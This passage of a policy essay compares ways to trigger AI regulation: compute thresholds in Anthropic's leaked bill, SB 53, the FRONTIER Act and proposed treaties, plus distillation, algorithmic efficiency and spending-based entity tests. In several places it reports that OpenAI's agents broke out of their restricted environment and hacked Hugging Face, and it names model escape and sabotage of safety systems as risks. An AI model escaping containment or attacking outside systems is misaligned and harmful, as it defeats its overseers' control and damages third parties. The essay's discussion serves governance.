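On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would check the models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

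Safety advocates thought the draft much too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim did think its provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company would revise the language on state laws.

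David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the draft from the opposite side, objecting to its compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks wrote that the bill as drafted "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He criticized the threshold again on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and puts the threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations it associates with the leading models.

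Sacks is right that start-ups can reach this threshold, counting only the cost of compute. At Denain and Wu's prices, 10²⁵ operations of pre-training cost between $12 million and $56 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

The Advanced AI Framework, a policy that Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers a developer only if its models require more than 10²⁵ operations and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a $20 million training run and $30 million in sales would be exempt. Z.ai, which spent $216 million on development compute in the year to June 2025, would probably have been exempt that year too.

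Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger if the draft dropped the financial test. Anthropic's statements suggest that the draft may have kept it. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino's statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), says the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language but leaves out some of what Anthropic wants. Anthropic had also praised SB 53's exemption for start-ups when it endorsed that bill. However, 24/7 Wall St.'s account of the draft mentions only the compute threshold.

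If the bill includes the revenue test, it could still cover more companies eventually. Any established software company with $500 million in AI revenue would come under the bill as soon as it trained one model above 10²⁵ operations, and training at that scale gets cheaper every year. The worry about small firms and independent developers would not apply to such a company, because the fixed cost of complying would be small beside its revenue.

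The claim that the line is 100 times too low is weaker. By Kaplan's figures, the gap is at most a factor of ten for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. By the same figures, California's threshold of 10²⁶ already misses most of the year's Claude models, and a threshold near 10²⁷ would miss more, a drawback that Sacks does not address. Europe applies its duties at 10²⁵ with no minimum revenue, so any developer that offers such a model there already has to assess and report its risks. An American law at the same level would add less to that developer's costs than to those of a firm that sells only in the United States.

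Anthropic's framework also says that the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, which could leave a compute threshold too high. It suggests that a test of what models can do might then be better.

### Proposed international agreements

Domestic laws use compute to decide who must write reports and run tests, while several proposed treaties would use it to decide what nobody may build. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. Researchers and campaigners wrote them, and no government has adopted any of the four.

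The strictest of four proposals from 2025 is a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" with a single ban. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* each combine a ban at a high level with licences at a lower one.

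| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Post-training | Speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) | Ban above 10²³ | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | Licence for changes that increase capability | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
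| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | none | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

The limits in these bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and their effects range from stopping only the largest projects to stopping much of today's work. Scher and colleagues' limit would have prohibited even the larger Olmo 3 model, which took about 1.1×10²⁴ operations to pre-train. The 10²⁷ limit would allow a company with a licence to build a model ten times the size of most Claude models released in 2026.

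A separate limit on post-training makes sense when people can already download powerful models. Someone who starts from one of those needs no pre-training, so a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations would still let them use up to that amount to improve the model. The lower limit of 10²³ reduces what they can add. It is less strict than it looks beside the main ban, because reinforcement learning uses chips so inefficiently. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning cost about $1.1 million at 5% utilisation, while 10²⁴ operations of pre-training cost about $1.9 million at 30%. The post-training limit therefore allows a tenth of the operations but more than half the spending. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used roughly 5×10²¹ operations, about a twentieth of the limit.

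Miotti and colleagues' licence requirement applies to any change that increases a model's capability, however little compute it takes. It therefore covers improvements that use too little compute to reach a fixed threshold, but regulators would have to measure capability before they could tell whether a developer had broken the rule.

Only the speed limits in these proposals could restrict inference directly. A cluster's peak speed does not depend on what it is running, so a cap on speed applies to training, experiments and inference unless the treaty exempts some of them. Executive Order 14110 had a milder rule, which required companies to report clusters above a certain speed. A speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 100 H100 chips, 10¹⁹ is about 10,000 and 10²⁰ is about 100,000. Miotti and colleagues would therefore require a licence for a cluster of little more than 100 H100s, even if its owner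 only ran finished models on it.

In *A Narrow Path*, the limit on cluster speed matters more than the limit on total operations. A cluster running at the maximum permitted 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, just over three years, to reach 10²⁷ operations, and more than ten years at a realistic 30% utilisation. Nobody would plan a training run that long. Aguirre's proposal allows faster clusters, which could reach the same total in 116 days at full speed, or about 13 months at 30%, so its two limits are about equally restrictive.

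Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. A facility a tenth of that size looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above. One thousand H100s at 30% utilisation could complete 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, in 39 days. Their proposed agreement therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards. Its monitoring threshold is 16 H100s, and inspectors could not find an undeclared cluster that small by looking for the building.

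## The view that counting training compute is enough

Today's laws leave most research compute, and all serving, out of a model's total. Some researchers think this is right because a regulator looking for dangerous models needs one early figure for each model, and they argue that training compute is the best one available. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for this view. A 2025 study of the same name, by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, reaches much the same conclusion, but the two are not independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both.

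### Why training compute works as a filter

The case starts from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. More compute gives a lower loss, which usually comes with greater abilities. Greater abilities bring greater risk, partly because a model that can find flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and partly because people rely more on a capable model, so its failures do more damage. Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss many times, but the links from loss to abilities and from abilities to risk are weaker. Heim and Koessler call compute "only a crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk.

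Supporters of this view prefer to count training compute mostly for practical reasons. A developer has to arrange its chips before it trains a model, so it can estimate the total in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it is trained or count its users until it is released. The arithmetic is simple. An Nvidia A100, an older chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at full speed would take about a year to perform 10²⁶. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it could check a developer's figure without seeing its data or methods. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold falls mostly on companies that can afford to comply. A developer that trains with less compute to avoid the rules should end up with a weaker model, which is less of a worry.

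Both studies propose using the threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model crossed it would have to notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine what restrictions the model needed. Heim and Koessler would let regulators attach some precautions directly to the threshold, provided developers could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

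A month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which responds to his question of whether a law should look at a system's actual risks regardless of how much its training cost. The article argues that if regulators did this for every new model, developers would have to run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that pose no foreseeable danger, and start-ups would suffer most.

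Missing a dangerous model is a much worse mistake for the filter than catching a harmless one, because the dangerous model gets no tests at all, while the harmless model's developer only has to run a round of them. Counting training compute is therefore enough only if dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. In 2024 this looked like a fairly safe assumption, since the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, according to the *Transformer* article.

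### Which operations to add up

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and rarely more than 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and other companies then fine-tune it further, so a total that included every round would keep changing.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, and excluding computation only for a stated reason. They admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. During that year, developers had released reasoning models and begun to rely more on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Few companies had said how they divided their compute, so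 the study relies partly on informal conversations with their employees.

Counting post-training compute makes little difference to which models are regulated. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. An extra fifth would push a model over a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if its pre-training had already used more than 8.3×10²⁵. Yet reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps.

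### Equal operations, unequal gains

An unweighted sum counts an operation used in post-training the same as one used in pre-training. Epoch AI's main evidence against this compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 at its "high" setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using that compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

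This comparison has two weaknesses. Epoch AI is guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1-high writes out much more reasoning for each question, so part of the gain comes from inference scaling. The second weakness makes it hard to say how much a post-training operation improves a model, but it doesn't help defenders of the threshold, because total training compute hardly changed whether the gain came from training or from longer reasoning.

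A regulator could try to correct the sum by giving post-training a weight, *w*:

weighted total = pre-training operations + *w* × post-training operations

Choosing *w* is difficult. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that post-training improvements can have the same effect as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If the improvements take a tenth as much compute as pre-training, a 5-fold gain implies a weight of 40 and a 20-fold gain a weight of 190. If they take a hundredth as much, the weights are 400 and 1,900. The right weight probably falls as developers use more compute for post-training. Epoch AI says that researchers understand little about how the different uses of compute interact.

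A weight isn't necessary if all developers gain equally from post-training, because their models would keep the same ranking and the regulator would only need a lower threshold. The sum becomes misleading when some developers gain more than others. OpenAI researchers credited good reward models, whose compute the usual totals leave out, for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used AI to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and scoring guides. The workarounds that Pistillo and Villalobos list, such as modifying an existing model, add to these differences. A company can also make a model more capable after training ends. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to outside tools and databases, which makes it much better at programming without changing its parameters.

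### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation creates a larger gap, because current policies typically count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher, which can take far more. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 2×10²⁶ operations would produce a student trained with 6×10²⁴, below both the California and EU thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, so a frontier developer might not be able to match that ratio.

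How much this matters depends on who owns the teacher. Sometimes one company owns both models, as when Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth. If the teacher crosses the threshold, the regulator already knows about the company and can ask about the student. But if the teacher belongs to someone else, the regulator may never learn of the student's developer. A company that trains on millions of answers from a rival's model, as Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing, gets some of the benefit of the rival's compute without reporting any of it.

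Counting the teacher's training in full would cause the opposite problem, because a small model for a phone would be classed as a frontier model if its teacher was one. Europe's rule on synthetic data, under which the compute used to generate the student's training text can count, partly addresses this. New York's legislature tried another approach in the first version of the RAISE Act, with a separate cost test for distilled models.

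### A fixed threshold and falling requirements

Algorithmic progress weakens a compute threshold even if every developer counts perfectly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts many models on one capability scale and combines their scores with estimates of training compute to calculate how much of the improvement at the frontier came from extra compute and how much from better methods. It finds that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

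The figures below apply that rate to a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations. The costs assume that chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 30% utilisation throughout, so they don't account for any fall in the price of computing.

| Years later | Operations needed | Cost of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $187 million |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | $31 million |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | $5 million |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | $0.9 million |

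The requirement falls below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months, and below 10²⁴, the strictest limit in the proposed treaties, after 31 months. Heim and Koessler expected that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. But a sixfold change in a year leaves legislatures little time to do so.

The lower rows of the table are less certain than the upper ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. If many of the improvements behind the sixfold rate work this way, models at 10²³ or 10²⁴ would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

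Other evidence suggests that followers catch up much faster. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall 60-fold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would need only 1.7×10²⁴ a year later. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the progress of the best methods. But if a regulator bases its threshold on the compute an inefficient developer used, a more efficient developer can reach the same capability while staying far below the threshold.

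A regulator also has to decide whether to look for the newest capabilities or keep track of known dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler report that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year. To keep catching only the largest runs, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to rise to 1.6×10²⁷ in two years. To keep catching every model as capable as today's 10²⁶ model, it would have to fall to 2.8×10²⁴ over the same period, which is nearly 600 times lower than 1.6×10²⁷. Erben and colleagues choose the first aim and suggest using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This makes sense if the main worry is an ability that no model has shown before. It does much less about a known dangerous ability that smaller companies can now afford to build. The *Transformer* article explicitly sets that problem aside.

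### Kaplan's disclosure and California's law

Kaplan's figure for 2026 is that most of the year's Claude models stayed within 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This is a problem even for a regulator that only wants to find the newest capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do.

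The disclosure started an argument on LessWrong the next day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and notes that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the figure includes post-training. backslashN called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs less compute than Plan A assumes, more clusters could build one in secret. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as hoped.

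Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most", and that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3×10²⁶ and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. If Nesov is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ still catches Anthropic's best models, as a filter should, but misses some that were close behind them.

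Nesov's other estimates show how little outsiders know. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3×10²⁶ operations, then considered a figure about four times lower after Kaplan's post. This mistake doesn't refute Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check training compute, because they mean people with access to records, such as cloud providers. But a regulator without that access couldn't have known which Opus models exceeded California's threshold.

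The legal effect in California depends on how each duty in SB 53 is worded. Some duties apply to a frontier developer as a company, but nearly all of them concern its frontier models. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that status has no expiry date. The table shows what the law requires for a model that falls below the threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | If the company has also trained a model above 10²⁶ | If it has never started one |
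|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | No duty for the smaller model | No duty |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No duty for the smaller model | No duty |
| Publish and follow a safety framework (revenue above $500 million) | Duty remains, but the framework can leave out the smaller model | No duty |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (revenue above $500 million) | Duty remains, but only for the larger models | No duty |
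| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Duty remains for the larger models | No duty |
| Leave safety staff free to report catastrophic dangers | Duty remains | No duty |

Anthropic is probably in the middle column. It would keep its obligations as a company, but the law would no longer require it to publish a safety report for most of the models it released this year. Anthropic has postponed a training run until January 2027, and Nesov expects that run to reach about 1.5×10²⁷ operations. Starting it would make Anthropic a frontier developer even if it had never trained a model above the threshold.

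Kaplan's count may also differ from California's. If Kaplan counted only the new training for each release, some Claude models could be below 10²⁶ by that count but above it under California's cumulative total. A student model distilled from a larger Claude would be easier to classify, because it starts with new parameters and California doesn't appear to add in the teacher's training.

These gaps matter because the law's main purpose is to collect information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they say. If most of a leading developer's models fall outside the law, the state learns much less from that developer. The law's threshold for reporting incidents also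 limits what the state learns. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet that threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reporting threshold mainly concerns the harm an incident causes, so lowering the compute threshold wouldn't have changed the answer.

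### Lowering the threshold, updating it or adding others

Defenders of training compute can reply that all this shows only that 10²⁶ is too high. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover any model that used even a fifth of California's figure. At the sixfold rate, though, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would offset only 15 months of progress, and then the law would have to change again.

Each reduction in the threshold also brings in smaller companies, which weakens one of the original arguments for using compute. Heim and Koessler worried about this because better methods and cheaper chips let less wealthy developers reach a given threshold. A law could avoid most of the problem with a revenue or spending test like the one in Anthropic's framework. Legislators could then set the compute threshold as low as the risk seemed to justify, because it would no longer have to protect start-ups.

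Regular updates would help, but lowering the threshold would take new legislation in California and under the FRONTIER Act. Even with annual updates, the threshold would be up to six times too high by the end of the year, unless the regulator set it low enough at the start to allow for that year's progress. Heim and Koessler also mention reasons regulators may have to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are harmless and improvements in society's ability to cope with attacks and failures. Epoch AI doubts that updates would be enough, because training methods are changing, as well as their efficiency, and changing the threshold doesn't add uncounted uses of compute to the total.

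Most defenders accept that compute will need to be combined with other measures. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or user numbers, to catch the most widely used. The *Transformer* article is open to counting reinforcement learning or even inference, and notes that versions of SB 1047 also covered models whose abilities matched those of models above the compute threshold. The article calls that clause "a bit of a fudge", since a developer has to test a model before knowing whether the clause applies.

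California may stop using a compute threshold for some duties. Recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 call for baseline safety standards for all AI developers and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Developers could not escape the baseline by using less compute. But if the baseline included expensive tests, start-ups would face the costs that compute thresholds were meant to spare them.

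## The view that the company's total spending should be the trigger

California's law probably requires no safety report for most of the Claude models released in 2026, although Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion building models in the first half of that year. A legislature could avoid this mismatch by regulating the company instead of the model. Under entity-based regulation, a developer's duties depend on the scale of its AI work as a whole, whether its latest model took 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁷.

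Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It has no compute threshold. They leave open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting the kind of constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

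### Risks that come from the whole company

Some of the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about have little to do with any one model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which then hacked Hugging Face, was partly a failure of this kind, because the company's containment didn't hold. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded by seeking to add language on containment to the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

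Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company's strongest model works well on its own but lacks secret information about biological weapons, which a much weaker model has. Each might pass its own tests, and the weaker one might fall below any compute threshold, but the company could connect them in an afternoon. The same problem can arise when a system runs hundreds of small models in parallel.

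Know-how also carries over from one model to the next. A developer might use a covered model to discover a better architecture, then use that architecture to train a second model below the threshold. A law based on training compute would have to specify whether the second model counts, and whether a third counts if the second was used to design it. A spending test avoids these questions because the company paid for the research that produced all three.

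Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law imposes many duties on banks according to their size, partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. But it regulates medicines one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks suits a company that keeps changing its models and serves them from its own data centres. It works less well for a developer that publishes a model's weights, since the developer can't later alter the copies people have downloaded.

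### One total instead of many definitions

A spending total also spares legislators from writing several definitions. If they set a per-model threshold instead, they have to decide how to count the computing used when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or when researchers apply a new technique that turns out to have no effect. If models ever learn continuously while serving customers, legislators will also have to separate computing used for training from computing used to answer questions. Companies have good reason to argue for whichever interpretation keeps them under the threshold.

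A trigger based on total development spending would count failed runs, experiments and final runs together. It would still require a boundary between development and serving, which continuous learning would blur too. A trigger based on all compute would not need this boundary, but it would also cover companies that only run other people's models.

Duties that apply to a company as a whole needn't depend on what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at fixed intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. The company would have to report such a decision whether it called it a release, an update or a new feature.

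Companies already keep accounts, which are the source of most public spending figures. Developers also set budgets before they spend, so they should know early whether a law will apply. In its yearly review of SB 53's definitions, California must consider how early a developer can tell it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A spending test does well on the first criterion. How simple and checkable it is depends on the accounts, which rarely have a line called "AI development" and often spread costs over several years, as OpenAI's did.

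### Revenue tests and spending tests

Existing American laws combine the two approaches, using a compute threshold to decide which developers are covered and company size to decide how much those developers have to do. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An AI company earns most of its revenue by serving customers, so revenue is a poor measure of how much research the company does.

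A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would therefore escape the heavier duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion when the essay's author last heard. The essay objects to the loophole in the draft that preceded the bill and credits the bill with closing it.

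The bill has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it deploys the model, and must report serious incidents. A developer reaches the second tier if, over the past 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and register with the government. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending must also hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety work continuously. About five companies would be in this top tier, by the essay's estimate.

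The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a developer couldn't reduce its total by spreading the cost of research over several years.

The upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so the loophole is only partly closed. The table applies each test to a hypothetical laboratory that has trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations, spends $2 billion a year on development and has no revenue.

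| Rule or proposal | Compute test | Money test | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Basic duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, second tier | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million and development spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Basic duties only |
| Anthropic's policy framework | Above 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered |
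| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute | None | AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered |

Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would put this laboratory in the second tier. The change would not cover models below the compute threshold, because the second tier's safety framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models. A company could spend $10 billion on development, release a strong model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations, and not have to report on it. A spending test closes that gap only if the duties also apply to the company's work as a whole.

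### A $1 billion trigger applied to three companies

Suppose a law covered every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on development compute. This test is a little narrower than the one in the sample statute because it leaves out salaries. The table scales spending for MiniMax and Z.ai up to a full year because their latest figures cover only part of 2025.

| Company | Development compute | Annual rate | Covered at $1 billion? |
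|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | Yes |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $189 million | No |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $366 million | No |

The exact threshold hardly matters for these companies, because any figure between $400 million and $4 billion would give the same result. Both would stay under $1 billion even if all their expenses, including staff and serving customers, counted as AI development. Epoch AI puts those expenses at $314 million for MiniMax and $312 million for Z.ai over the same periods, or about $420 million and $620 million at an annual rate.

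The result depends on including research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only about $480 million on its final training runs in 2024. A $1 billion trigger that counted only those runs would probably have missed OpenAI, even though it was spending $5 billion on building models.

These figures are also out of date. If Z.ai's spending had grown threefold a year, as OpenAI's total compute spending has, its annual rate would have passed $1 billion within a year, and MiniMax's would have done so in the second year. But the trigger would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when its entire compute bill was $433 million.

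The FRONTIER Act's spending test is much lower, at $1 billion over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. Z.ai would have met it by spending at its early 2025 rate for three years. But Z.ai's final runs in the year to June 2025 cost about $27 million. At Denain and Wu's prices, pre-training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs at least $120 million, so Z.ai almost certainly trained no frontier model that year. The bill would therefore have placed no duties on it, however much it spent on research.

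### Big spenders and cheap followers

The best-known criticism of company-level triggers is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the expert group that Governor Newsom asked for advice when he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because they can cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying AI out, while missing small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount.

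A test of AI spending largely answers the point about huge companies, because a supermarket chain's revenue doesn't count towards it. The sample statute also counts only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a carmaker could spend $2 billion on self-driving software without being covered. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on any kind of AI, so if a carmaker also trained one frontier model, its self-driving budget would count towards the upper tiers.

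The trigger would still cover some companies that spent $1 billion but are harmless because their models are mediocre. This seems tolerable if the duties are mainly reports and audits, which would cost little relative to such a budget. It would be harder to defend if the duties included licences or limits on research.

The point about DeepSeek is much harder to answer, since a follower spends less because the leaders have done the expensive work. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may fall short if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. They think a separate entity-based regime might work for a few such developers. If there were many, governments might consider strict rules on using and possessing powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan see as a serious risk to personal liberty. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical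 infrastructure, but say they have no very good answer to the wider problem.

Supporters of a spending trigger argue that the leading companies will still pose risks of their own, and that society needs to learn about those first. But like a compute threshold that follows the frontier, a $1 billion spending trigger would miss most of the people able to build a dangerous ability once it is cheap to reproduce. Reaching more of them would take a threshold that applies to models, though that would also miss many. For now, the Institute for Law & AI prefers compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones.

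### Isolating the spending and pricing it

Outsiders can only guess how much Google and Meta spend on building general-purpose models, but this may not matter for the largest companies. The low end of Epoch AI's range puts Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about a million H100s. Renting that for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost nearly $18 billion. Even if owning the chips cost Google half as much and DeepMind used only an eighth of them for development, that would still come to about $1.1 billion. The difficult cases are conglomerates close to the spending threshold, where a judgement about shared data centres could decide whether the rules apply.

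A company near the spending threshold could also split its research among subsidiaries. In banking and labour law, courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to hide would be obvious. That argument is weaker for a private company whose accounts nobody outside sees. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and compliance was poor. A spending trigger therefore needs an auditor, or a regulator with the power to inspect the books.

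Counting safety costs toward the total can also discourage safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that accounting rules should avoid this. The FRONTIER Act's total includes security and evaluation, so a company just below a tier could put off safety tests to stay below it. Leaving those costs out would remove that incentive but give companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety work.

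Any rule written in dollars loosens as chips get cheaper. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the SB 1047 veto, Ball counted this in favour of cost tests because it protects smaller companies. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, $1 billion buys about 5.3×10²⁶ operations of pre-training. If the price halved within a year, $1 billion would buy twice as many. With the sixfold yearly gain from better methods as well, a company spending just under a $1 billion trigger could do what would have taken $12 billion a year earlier.

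Growth in the leaders' budgets has the opposite effect, because $1 billion was a fifth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024 and about an eighth in 2025. As with a compute threshold, a regulator would have to choose between raising the trigger to follow the leaders and lowering it to keep track of known dangers. To follow the leaders, it could tie the trigger to the largest developer's spending. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests, like its compute threshold, could only go up.

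## The view that research and serving should be reported and limited separately

A spending trigger decides which companies a law covers, but a covered company can still divide its chips between development and serving customers however it likes. Some researchers think regulators should pay most attention to that division. If the main danger is that AI improves faster than people can make it safe, the compute that matters is the compute used to build stronger models. Serving a finished model to customers mostly doesn't produce a stronger one, so a rule could slow development without restricting that service.

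### Why slow research and spare customers

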